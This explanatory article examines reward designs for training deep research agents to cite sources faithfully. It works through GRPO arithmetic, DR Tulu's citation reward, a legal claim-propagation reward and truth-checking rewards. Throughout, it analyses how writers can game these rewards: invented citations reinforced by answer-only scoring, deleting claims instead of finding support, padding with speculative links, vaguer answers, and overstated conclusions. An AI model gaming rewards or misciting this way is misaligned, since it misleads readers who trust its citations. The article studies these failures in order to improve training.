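# Rewarding report writers for claims that their fetched sources support

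## Report-writing agents, their tool logs and what a reward can check

A deep research agent is a language model, or a team of them, that takes a question, searches the web on its own and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, and several research groups have released open versions. The citations let a reader check the report without redoing the research.

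Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a scoring rule (the reward) grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the rule can compare the model's answer with the known one. A report of several thousand words has no answer key, so the reward's designer has to choose properties of the report that a program can check. Some rewards split the report into claims (statements that can be checked) and compare each claim with the text of the pages the agent fetched.

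### One rollout and its log

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. When its job is to write a report, it is also called the writer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first search to the finished text. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on puzzle-like questions. One question, for example, leads from a hospital charity, through a Canadian city known for its stone buildings, to a scenic road, and asks which body took over that road in the early 1970s.

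The agent repeats a loop in which it writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives the tool's output. It has three tools. The search tool takes a query and returns the title, address and a short snippet of each top result. The open tool takes an address and returns the first 10,000 characters of the page. The find tool takes a keyword and returns the text around each match in the open page. One version of the agent went through 41 rounds before its last message, which gave a short explanation with a web address after each statement, and then the answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. A full report is much longer, but the agent produces it in the same way.

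The tool log records every query, every address opened, and the text that came back. Keeping it takes little extra work, because the software that runs the tools has to pass that text to the model anyway.

The log often holds less than the whole page. When pages are cut off at 10,000 characters, a passage near the end of a long article enters the log only if a keyword search returns it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) traced how two recent models wrote 65 reports each with ordinary web search. GPT-5.6 Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters, and opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. An agent that "retrieved" a page may therefore have seen the whole article or only a paragraph of it.

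Many systems also divide the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines three open-source agents in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The log contains the original page text, but the model that writes the final sentence may never have received it. In one of the three agents, Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports started with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were content that its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that was in the notes. The split is approximate because the automatic labels matched human ones on 76% of 50 test sentences.

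### How GRPO turns rewards into training

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is a widely used way to train search agents. The policy produces several rollouts for the same question and the reward scores each one. The method then computes an "advantage" for every rollout:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, with a cap on the size of each update. Zhang and colleagues apply this only to words the model wrote, leaving out the text that the tools returned. Each rollout is judged relative to its group, so a mediocre one becomes more likely if the rest are worse.

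Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the question about the road. The table shows two possible rewards for each attempt. The first is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second is the share of claims that the cited pages support.

| Rollout | Citations | Answer reward | Advantage | Share of claims supported | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right answer | Sound | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.34 |
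| B, right answer | Several invented addresses | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| C, right answer | Real pages that do not support the claims | 1 | +0.58 | 0.3 | −1.34 |
| D, wrong answer | Mostly sound | 0 | −1.73 | 0.7 | +0.45 |

The answer rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the three rollouts with right answers, A, B and C, each get an advantage of 0.25 ÷ 0.43, or +0.58. Training strengthens the invented addresses in B as much as the careful citations in A, because the reward doesn't take the citations as input. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

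The last column separates A from B and C, but D also gains, although its answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem. They check a list of statements derived from the question, rather than every claim in the agent's text, and reward the supported ones only when the final answer is right. When they rewarded supported statements regardless of the final answer, their smaller model scored 13.3% instead of 17.5% on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts.

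An answer-only reward also does damage in practice. The version of the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained on answers alone stopped after 21 rounds on the road question. It considered Ottawa and St. Paul as the stone city and settled on neither (the city is Kingston, Ontario). It got the right answer from the last few links of the puzzle, so an answer-only reward would still give it full credit. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all versions of their larger model solved, answer-only training cut the average number of cited pages from 3.8 to 3.5, and the number of supported statements from 6.2 to 5.3 out of about 10. Training with the citation check raised them to 4.3 and 6.6. These shifts are modest and come from one model, but they are in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

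### Four questions about one citation

In the 41-round rollout, the agent wrote, in substance, that Ontario's Department of Highways transferred the Thousand Islands Parkway to the St. Lawrence Parks Commission on 8 September 1970, followed by the URL of the Wikipedia article on the parkway. This sentence could fail in four separate ways, and people who complain of "hallucinated citations" may mean any of them.

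A program can check whether a cited page exists by requesting its address. Invented addresses have had the most publicity and are probably the easiest failure to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a rate of 3–13% for mostly 2025 models, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no citations in the literature test of *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026).

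Only the tool log can show whether the agent retrieved a page it cites. A language model's training data contains many Wikipedia addresses, so the model can give a real one without opening it, and the sentence it cites the page for might even be correct.

To check whether a page supports a claim, a person or a model has to compare the claim with the page's text. A model that does this is called the verifier. It may be an entailment model (a small classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another) or an LLM judge (a general language model instructed to grade). The fetched article mentions the transfer and gives the same date, so the claim passes. If the writer had put 1972, the claim would fail, even though the page exists and the agent opened it.

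Whether the claim is true depends on what happened in Ontario in 1970. If the Wikipedia article has the date wrong, the sentence is false even though it passes the other three tests.

Faithfulness is whether a report as a whole says what its sources say, even if the sources are wrong. Factuality is whether the report's claims are true. A reward that reads only the tool log can check whether a source was retrieved by looking up its address, and can use a verifier to estimate whether the source supports the claim. If the log holds the page's text, that also shows the page exists. The reward can't check whether a claim is true, except to the extent that the fetched pages are accurate.

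Measurements confirm that a report can have one of these properties without the others. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on open biomedical questions, three models produced 4,649 citations to papers that exist. An LLM judge found that 37% of those papers supported the claim, 47% supported it in part, and 16% were the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so some of the papers rated as partial support may have fully supported the claim in their full text. Faithfulness and factuality also diverge. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 79% of the cited statements in OpenAI's reports and 73% in Google's matched their source. Of the uncited statements, 96% and 92% were true, according to a majority vote of two Gemini models with web access. By these figures, an uncited statement in a mid-2025 report was more likely to be true than a cited statement was to match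 its source.

Two further measures score how well a report's citations support its claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that the cited sources do support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to the claim they accompany. Suppose a report makes ten claims that need a source, puts citations on eight, and the cited pages support six. Its recall is 6 out of 10. If those eight claims carry twelve citations and nine are relevant, its precision is 9 out of 12. A writer can raise recall by attaching five links to every sentence, which lowers precision, or protect precision by citing only its safest sentences, which lowers recall.

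Papers use these words inconsistently. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as supported claims divided by cited claims, which would be 6 out of 8 in the example, and groundedness as supported claims divided by all claims. *DRBench* (2025) labels a claim "factual" when the cited document supports it and "unfactual" when it has no citation, so its factuality score measures support rather than truth.

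### Where claim-level measurement came from

The idea of checking claims against sources is older than research agents. In 2021 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a standard, "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), in which human raters judged whether a sentence would be true with "according to this source" in front of it. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, checked atomic claims, each stating a single fact, instead of sentences. It split machine-written biographies into these claims and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark by Tianyu Gao and colleagues, introduced citation recall and precision for answers with references and used an entailment model in place of human raters.

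All three are now outdated as tests of models, since the systems they graded wrote short passages, but their methods are still in use. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) has an LLM judge extract pairs of statement and web address from a report, remove duplicates, download each page again and decide whether it supports the statement. The reward that Zhang and colleagues use takes the text of the cited pages from the rollout instead of downloading it.

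### How often deployed agents miscite

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, grades reports on 100 tasks derived from real user requests, using criteria that experts wrote. The best system, which was Perplexity's own, scored 64.6% on citation quality and 67.9% on factual accuracy. These scores are weighted, and a report loses points for omitting an expected fact as well as for getting it wrong, so they are not the percentages of citations and claims that were correct. The system's overall score ranged from 50% to 76% depending on which model acted as judge, but the same four systems scored highest with every judge.

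*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting how often cited pages support the claims attached to them. It ran 14 models as research agents, downloaded every cited page and checked separately whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Letting the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, lowered this share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method is strict because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the failures may be sentences that the link was never meant to cover.

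Chen and colleagues got somewhat higher figures with a different pipeline. In first drafts from four agents, the sources supported 63–83% of cited claims, but only 29–65% of all claims. Revision tended to reduce this support. When they asked Perplexity's agent only to reflect on its report and revise it, the share of its cited claims that were supported fell from 72% to 16% on one set of questions.

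Everyday chat with web search looks no better. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran a parallel experiment on the companies' models. The citation right after a claim supported it for 30–46% of claims. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the search had returned. Much of the rest was supported by a link elsewhere in the answer or by a search result that the model never cited.

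The most recent figures, from October 2026, measure how often reports overstate their conclusions. Singha Roy and colleagues extracted each report's main conclusions, had one agent gather supporting evidence from all the cited documents and another gather qualifications and counter-evidence, and then had a judge rate how far each conclusion overreached. In every pairing of seven systems with four question sets, the judge rated at least 22% of conclusions materially stronger than the evidence. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags in a sample, so the true rates could be much lower. An overstated conclusion can have a supporting passage behind each of its citations, so a verifier that compares one claim with one page would accept it. The agents seem to overstate partly because they read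 so little. When they were given the full text of the cited documents and told to match the strength of claims to the evidence, Luna's share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% and Sonnet 5's from 61% to 25%, though either change alone helped much less.

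## The case for checking every claim against the pages the agent fetched

An instruction to match claims to the evidence, like the one Singha Roy and colleagues gave their agents, works only while it is in the prompt. Developers can also try to train the model to do this without being told, using a reward that rises as the agent's own sources support more of the report's claims.

### The log as an answer key

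The verifier can use the text in the tool log, so scoring needs no new search and still works if a page has since changed or disappeared. The log also makes comparisons fair within a GRPO group, where each report may rest on different pages. A report on the Thousand Islands Parkway that drew on Wikipedia and one that drew on a government archive can both get full marks, because the verifier checks each against its own sources.

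The verifier also has an easier job than a fact-checker. It has to decide whether one passage supports one statement, which takes reading comprehension but no knowledge of Ontario's roads. A judge that grades a report without documents has to rely on what it retained from training, which can't include later events. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe this as a general obstacle to training research agents, because accurate grading often takes more, and more recent, information than the grading model has.

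Checking claims against the fetched pages also doesn't require anyone to write a reference answer. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an open 8-billion-parameter model that writes research reports, mainly with rubric rewards on roughly 9,000 questions. Each question needed its own criteria, and another model wrote many of these from search results and added more during training. But the part of the reward that checks citations requires only the question, the report and the retrieved text, so a developer can apply it to any question that users ask, including questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

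Readers usually don't know the subject well enough to judge a report, but they can follow a link and check whether the page supports the sentence. A reward computed from the log measures roughly that support. A true statement with no source gets no credit, and supporters of the approach would say it deserves none, because the reader can't tell it from a false one. However, most of the uncited statements that Li and colleagues checked were true, and a strict version of the reward would treat many of them as failures.

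Checking every claim also suits GRPO, which learns from differences in score between rollouts of the same prompt. Right-or-wrong rewards often produce ties, and the model learns nothing from them. When the score is the fraction of claims supported, a report with fifty claims can score anything from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, so two rollouts seldom tie.

### Human raters, then an entailment model

The argument about readers goes back at least to GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to answer questions and quote its evidence. The system sent each question to Google Search and gave the model long extracts from the results. The model then wrote an answer, the title of a document and a quotation from that document. The software could restrict the quotation to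 text that appeared word for word in the document, which ruled out invented quotes.

Human raters then decided whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. The evidence had to be enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they needed more information, or knew that the answer was false, they had to mark it as unsupported. Their judgments of support therefore depended slightly on their own knowledge, which later automatic checks leave out.

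Menick and colleagues also had raters choose between pairs of answers, and used 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer. They gave this network the quotation but not the rest of the document, so that it judged from the same evidence as a human user. They preferred quotations to links partly because a person can check a sentence or two much faster than a whole web page.

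On short factual questions, raters found 50% of the model's answers both plausible and supported before reinforcement learning and 61% after it. On questions that called for an explanation, the share rose from 36% to 46%. The test sets had fewer than 130 questions, so each figure has a margin of about 7 points either way and the size of the gain is uncertain. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 candidate answers on the short questions, or the best of 16 on the explanations, helped more, raising the shares to 80% and 67%. Human-selected answers and evidence scored 84% on the short questions. But the model was no more truthful than before on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that tend to draw false answers, partly because a document about a fictional world can support an answer as well as any other document can.

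GopherCite needed a large supply of human ratings, and it attached one quotation to one answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the raters with an entailment model and graded answers of several sentences. Their writer, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, received a question with a handful of retrieved passages and wrote an answer that cited them by number. The reward had three terms:

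- Correctness: plus 0.2 for each item on a list of key facts that the answer contained, and minus 0.2 for each one it lacked.
- Citation recall: plus 0.2 for each sentence that followed from its cited passages, and minus 0.2 for each that didn't.
- Citation precision: plus 0.2 for each citation that helped to support its sentence, and minus 0.2 for each that didn't.

Only the correctness term needs a reference list of key facts. The entailment model can compute the citation terms for any question if it has the passages.

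The terms are sums, so each additional supported sentence with one useful citation adds 0.4. Most later designs take an average instead, so an extra claim raises the reward only if it scores better than the rest of the report. This removes the incentive to pad, but it also encourages writers to leave out anything doubtful.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the placement of rewards in the text matters. In one version, they assigned the recall score to the last word of each sentence and the precision score to the end of each citation. In the other, they gave the model the same total at the end of the answer. The detailed version did better on almost every measure, including when they used the rewards to select training examples instead of for reinforcement learning. The model is old and the answers were short, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current agents. But the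 result suggests that scoring each sentence and citation separately trains a writer better than giving it only a total.

### Scoring each claim against its snippets

Shao and colleagues adapted the method to DR Tulu, an agent that does its own searching. DR Tulu puts each cited statement inside a tag with a source ID. The software keeps a "citation store", which pairs each ID with the text snippet a tool returned. The reward is computed as follows.

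1. A program extracts the claims and notes which IDs, if any, each one cites. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, who reuse the reward, explain their version of this step: the text inside a tag is a cited claim, and the text outside the tags counts as uncited claims.
2. For a cited claim, the program joins all the cited snippets together, and an LLM judge rates their support as full (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a source. If it does, the support score is 0, and if not, 1.
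3. The judge rates the joined snippets as relevant to the claim (1) or irrelevant (0). An uncited claim automatically gets 1.
4. The program combines support and relevance into an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. If both are zero, so is the F1.
5. It averages the F1 scores over all claims, and separately works out what share of the cited IDs exist in the store.

With r for support and p for relevance, the formulas are:

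F1 of a claim = 2 × r × p ÷ (r + p)

citation reward = 0.6 × mean F1 + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that resolve

Suppose a short report makes five claims.

| Claim | Support | Relevance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a snippet that confirms it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites a snippet that confirms most of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Cites a snippet about a different road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites an ID that the model made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
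| Linking sentence that needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean F1 is 2.667 ÷ 5, or 0.533. Three of the four cited IDs resolve, a fraction of 0.75. The reward is 0.6 × 0.533 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.62.

The writer could raise the reward to 0.74 by finding a snippet that fully supports the third claim. Deleting that claim and its citation would give 0.67. Finding support scores higher, as it should, but deletion needs no further searching and always succeeds.

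The relevance test adds little to the F1 score. F1 is zero whenever support is zero, and snippets that give a claim any support are almost certainly relevant to it. The test can therefore change a score only if the judge says that a text supports a claim but is unrelated to it. It also doesn't catch surplus citations, because the judge reads all the snippets for a claim as one text. A claim with one good source and four useless ones can still get full marks. The precision term that Huang and colleagues used checked each citation separately, so it would have lowered the score for the four useless ones.

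A partly supported claim with a relevance of 1 earns 0.667 rather than 0.5, because the score is the harmonic mean of support and relevance. How generous this is depends on the instructions to the judge. Under the instructions that Zhu and colleagues print, a claim is partly supported if the snippet backs more than half of it and a small part is missing from the snippet or contradicts it. A sentence that gives the right road and department but the wrong year could therefore earn two-thirds of the score of a correct one.

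The judge reads snippets, which may be much shorter than the pages they come from. Shao and colleagues want citations to be as local as possible so that a reader can find the supporting words at once, much as GopherCite's users could. Short texts are also easier for the judge. But a snippet can leave out a qualification. If it includes the finding that a drug relieved symptoms but omits the next paragraph, which limits the finding to patients under forty, the judge will pass the unrestricted claim. The judge can also reject a claim because the supporting sentence is elsewhere on the same page. A reward that compares claims with search snippets also gives an agent no reason to open the page.

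Other groups have adopted the design. Zhu and colleagues keep the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but make the second part depend on more than valid IDs. Very short tagged phrases no longer count in full, and the score rises if citations are spread through the report and come from at least six sources. The length rule makes it harder to earn credit for trivial fragments. The other additions concern presentation, since a report can be faithful to its sources even if it cites only three. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original two parts but makes the F1 optional. Without the F1, the citation reward checks only that the IDs are real, not whether the sources support the claims.

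In all these systems, the citation reward is a small part of the total. Zhu and colleagues give it a weight of 0.2, against 0.5 for the rubric, and Terzolo and colleagues give it 0.1, against 0.7. Under the weights of Zhu and colleagues, repairing one unsupported claim in a report with fifty claims adds 0.6 ÷ 50 to the citation reward, and so 0.0024 to the total. If the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, moving up one point on the five-point scale for one of them adds 0.0125, about five times as much. Because GRPO rescales the total within each group, the relative sizes of these gains determine what the model learns, and they favour covering another topic over fixing a citation. Shao and colleagues switched the citation reward off after 650 of their 4,000 training steps, because it had stopped helping and was slowing training, and switched it on again for the last 650 when citation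 quality fell.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies the same principle before there is a report to check. Its reward for search agents combines the correctness of the final answer with a test of whether the agent's reasoning agrees with the text it retrieved. A claim-by-claim check of the report can detect an agent's earlier misreading only if that misreading appears in the final text.

### Paragraphs as evidence, and credit for inference

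Writers rarely put a link after every sentence. A paragraph may cite a document in its first sentence, draw on it for three more and end with a conclusion from all of them. One reward for legal research agents is designed to handle this. An LLM judge reads the report paragraph by paragraph, extracts atomic claims and rewrites each to stand alone, a step called decontextualisation. The judge drops linking phrases at this stage, so it doesn't need to decide later whether they require a source.

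The program then collects every citation in the paragraph and loads the documents behind them from a cache or database. The judge compares the paragraph's claims, in batches, with successive chunks of those documents until it reaches a verdict. If the paragraph has no citations, its claims are "uncited" without further checking. The factuality score is the average of these weights over all claims:

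| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Entailed: the evidence supports the claim | 1.0 |
| Partial: the evidence supports some of it | 0.5 |
| Uncited: no evidence for it | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant: the cited evidence is about something else | 0.05 |
| Contradicting: the evidence conflicts with it | 0.0 |

The order ranks an irrelevant citation below no citation, which should discourage writers from adding links to unsupported sentences just to make a report look well researched. But the deterrent is weak. Leaving a claim uncited earns 0.1. Citing a page that might support it earns 1.0 if the page does and 0.05 if the page is irrelevant, so adding the citation raises the expected reward whenever the chance of support exceeds about 5%. Even if failure means that the page contradicts the claim, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

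Under these weights, a contradicted claim also scores only slightly lower than an uncited one. In a report with fifty claims, turning an uncited claim into a supported one raises the score by 0.018, while turning a contradicted claim into an uncited one raises it by only 0.002. Many readers would consider the second change more important, because a false citation can lead them to trust a claim they would have treated with caution if it had no source. Giving contradictions a negative weight could address this, but it would also lower the score further whenever the judge mistakenly finds a contradiction.

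Because the reward averages claim scores, any claim that scores below the report's current average pulls it down. A report at 0.7 therefore scores higher whenever the writer cuts an uncited claim, even a true and useful one. To address this, the same developers add a bonus for the number of supported claims in a related reward for answers based on supplied documents. The bonus grows more slowly as that number rises, and it is there so that an answer can't score well by making only one or two easy claims.

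The most distinctive part of the legal reward is a step called claim propagation. It answers a serious objection to checking claims one at a time, which is that a good report contains conclusions no source states. For example, if one cited document gives a company's revenue as $10 million in 2023 and another gives $12 million in 2024, the writer may add that revenue grew by 20%. A verifier that checks each document alone will reject that sentence because neither document contains the figure, and a writer trained on such verdicts would learn to list facts without connecting them.

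To prevent this, a second LLM judge takes the claims labelled uncited or irrelevant and looks for verified claims that imply them, singly or together. A claim implied in this way counts as entailed and gets the full weight of 1.0, and it can then help support other claims. In the example, the two revenue figures together imply the 20% growth. If the writer had called that growth "the fastest in the industry", nothing would imply the claim and its weight would stay at 0.1. Claims that contradict their evidence aren't eligible for this second check.

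DR Tulu's reward gives conclusions credit without checking whether they follow from the facts before them. Under the instructions that Zhu and colleagues use, the judge only classifies the sentence, and a summary that comes after cited claims gets full marks because it doesn't need a citation of its own. Propagation does check whether the summary follows from those claims, which matters because the overstated conclusions that Singha Roy and colleagues found are often summaries of this kind.

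The chain can also pass on errors. If the first judge wrongly accepts a claim, whatever follows from that claim may be accepted too. If three inferences each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 14% chance that at least one is wrong. Propagation also can't detect what the writer left out. The 20% still follows from the two revenue figures even if a third document, also cited in the report, says that most of the growth came from an acquisition.

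### Letting the rubric score limit the citation score

A report can be faithful and useless. If it answers a different question with perfect citations, every claim passes. DR Tulu's reward adds its citation score to a rubric score, so good citations can partly make up for a poor answer. Another open deep research agent uses a formula that removes this possibility:

reward = 0.75 × rubric score + 0.25 × citation score × rubric score

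To compute the citation score, a program extracts each pair of a fact and the web address cited for it, removes duplicates and retrieves the pages. GPT-5-mini labels each pair as supported, unsupported or unknown. The score is the number of supported pairs divided by the total number of supported and unsupported pairs, ignoring unknown ones. For example, a report with six supported, two unsupported and four unknown pairs scores 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. A report without citations scores 0.

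Citations affect the reward more when the rubric score is higher. If the rubric score is 1, the reward ranges from 0.75 when no citations are supported to 1 when all are. If it is 0.5, the reward ranges from 0.375 to 0.5. If it is 0, the reward is 0 regardless of the citations.

For open-ended questions, a judge compares the report with a reference report, and the program converts the result into one of five levels: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A report at level 0.75 with perfect citations gets 0.75, the same as a report at level 1 whose citations all fail. At every lower level, a report with perfect citations scores below a report one level higher whose citations all fail. Faithfulness can therefore separate reports of the same quality, but it can never move a report ahead of one that the judge rates a level higher.

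Someone who thinks an unsupported report is worth very little would want a different formula, such as multiplying the two scores outright, which would make the reward zero if either score was zero. But that formula would penalize good reports more harshly whenever the verifier was wrong. The 75% floor limits the penalty for good reports in those cases, but it also limits the penalty for unfaithful ones.

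This reward also loses part of the advantage of working without reference answers. The citation score doesn't need them, but for open-ended questions it has no effect until a person or model has written a report to compare against.

### How the designs treat missing citations

The three rewards differ in what they count and where they look for evidence.

| | DR Tulu, by Shao and colleagues | Paragraph-based legal reward | Reward limited by the rubric |
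|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tagged statement, or text outside the tags | Atomic claim taken from a paragraph | Pair of a fact and a web address |
| Evidence | Retrieved snippets with the cited IDs | Documents cited in the same paragraph, read in chunks | Cited web page, retrieved for the check |
| Verifier | GPT-4.1-mini, rating support and relevance | LLM judge, with a second pass for implied claims | GPT-5-mini, with three labels |
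| Uncited claims | 0 if they need a source, 1 if they don't | 0.1, or 1 if verified claims imply them | Left out of the score |

Only DR Tulu's reward restricts the evidence to text that the agent's tools returned. The other rewards use whatever document the report cites, so a citation can pass even if the agent never opened the page.

All three also reduce their verdicts to one number for the whole report before GRPO uses them. The verifier identifies which sentences failed, but training still raises or lowers the probability of good and bad sentences together. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in shorter answers. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would increase the probability of 75.5% of those that the model had written itself and supported properly, but also of 58.8% of the empty ones, which say no more than the question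 did. Pham and colleagues give each sentence its own advantage, returning to the idea behind Huang and colleagues' detailed rewards. They also withhold credit from copied sentences, because a sentence lifted from the source is almost certain to pass.

How the reward treats uncited claims has the most visible effect on what a writer should do. Suppose again that a report has ten claims that need a source, and that eight have citations, six of them sound. The two bad citations lead to real but irrelevant pages, and nothing else in the report supports or implies the four failing claims. The writer can leave the report as it is, remove the two bad citations but keep the sentences, or replace those citations with sources that support the claims.

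| Version of the report | DR Tulu's citation reward | Legal factuality score | Citation score before the rubric is applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Two bad citations removed | 0.76 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Two bad citations replaced with good ones | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Under DR Tulu's reward and the legal one, the writer gains little or nothing by removing the citations and a lot by finding real sources. When the score leaves out uncited claims, removing a bad citation raises the score as much as replacing it, and takes no further research. The report would then have a perfect citation score with four unsourced claims instead of two, and only the rubric could still lower its reward for that.

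## The case for checking claims against fresh evidence about the world

When the reward is computed from the tool log, the writer chooses the evidence it is graded against. Suppose two rollouts answer a question about a food supplement. In one, the agent reads a shop's product page and reports that the supplement cures migraine. In the other, it reads a review of clinical trials and reports a small, uncertain benefit. Both reports match their sources, so both get full marks. The agent may even score more reliably with the shop's page, because a flat statement is easier to repeat correctly than a qualified one. Selective reading is also rewarded, because an agent that stops at the first favourable study has nothing in its log that contradicts its report.

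Alternatively, the verifier can look for evidence itself. The reward then depends on whether a claim is true, as far as a search can establish, and citing a bad page no longer helps the writer. True statements can also earn credit without a citation.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) applies this idea to whole research reports. Its fact-checking agent extracts statements from each part of a report, searches for evidence and labels every statement Right, Wrong or Unknown. The agent in *DeepFact* (2026) works similarly and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. Both systems evaluate finished reports and don't train the models that write them.

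Most of the evidence from training comes from models that answered from memory. Such a model often makes errors by guessing when it lacks a fact, and training can teach it to leave the guess out. A research agent can also make errors by misreading the pages it finds or relying on a bad one. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how a truth reward changes a model's writing, but weak evidence that it would make an agent choose better pages, which is the main attraction of the approach.

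### Short answers, vague answers and irrelevant facts

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is a common way to score long answers. One model extracts the verifiable claims, a program runs a web search for each, and another model checks whether the results support it. The answer's factual precision is the share of these claims that the results support.

A model can raise its precision by making fewer or vaguer claims, without getting anything right that it used to get wrong. One correct fact scores 100%, the same as fifty, and is much easier to produce. A vague claim such as "The province transferred the parkway in the twentieth century" is also less likely to fail a check than one with a specific date.

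A long, precise answer can also be almost useless because most of it is irrelevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Their reward, first released in August 2025, has terms to discourage each of these habits. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Any other answer gets:

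reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 if not. The fraction is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The logarithm rewards detail, at a diminishing rate, and W rewards relevance and general quality. λ and μ are the weights on these two terms.

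Suppose two answers make 40 claims each. One stays on the question and has 34 supported claims, so its precision term is 34 ÷ 41, or 0.829. The other drifts into general facts and has 38 supported claims, so its precision term is 0.927. With μ at 0.1 and λ at 0, winning the comparison raises the relevant answer's score to 0.929, slightly above the other's. If the drifting answer had one more supported claim, it would score higher despite losing the comparison.

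Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a writer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,000 factual questions written by Llama 4. For 3,000 of the questions, they sampled ten answers to each and fine-tuned the writer on the most precise one. They trained it with GRPO on the other 4,000, sampling four answers per question. Separate 70-billion-parameter models extracted and checked the claims in the answers.

They then tested the writer on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The averages below show what each term contributed.

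| Reward used in GRPO | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

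The relevance term produced most of the benefit. It lowered precision by less than two points but turned a losing record against the untrained model into a winning one. The detail term on its own made the irrelevance worse, and the main model omits it by setting λ to 0.

The number of supported facts rose when precision alone was rewarded, so the table doesn't show that this reward produces short answers. This may be partly because the formula adds 1 to the number of claims in the denominator. A perfect answer with one claim gets 0.5 and a perfect answer with fifty gets 0.98, so the formula favours longer answers even without the detail term. Answers did get shorter in the fine-tuning stage, where precision was the only criterion for choosing among the ten answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported facts fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

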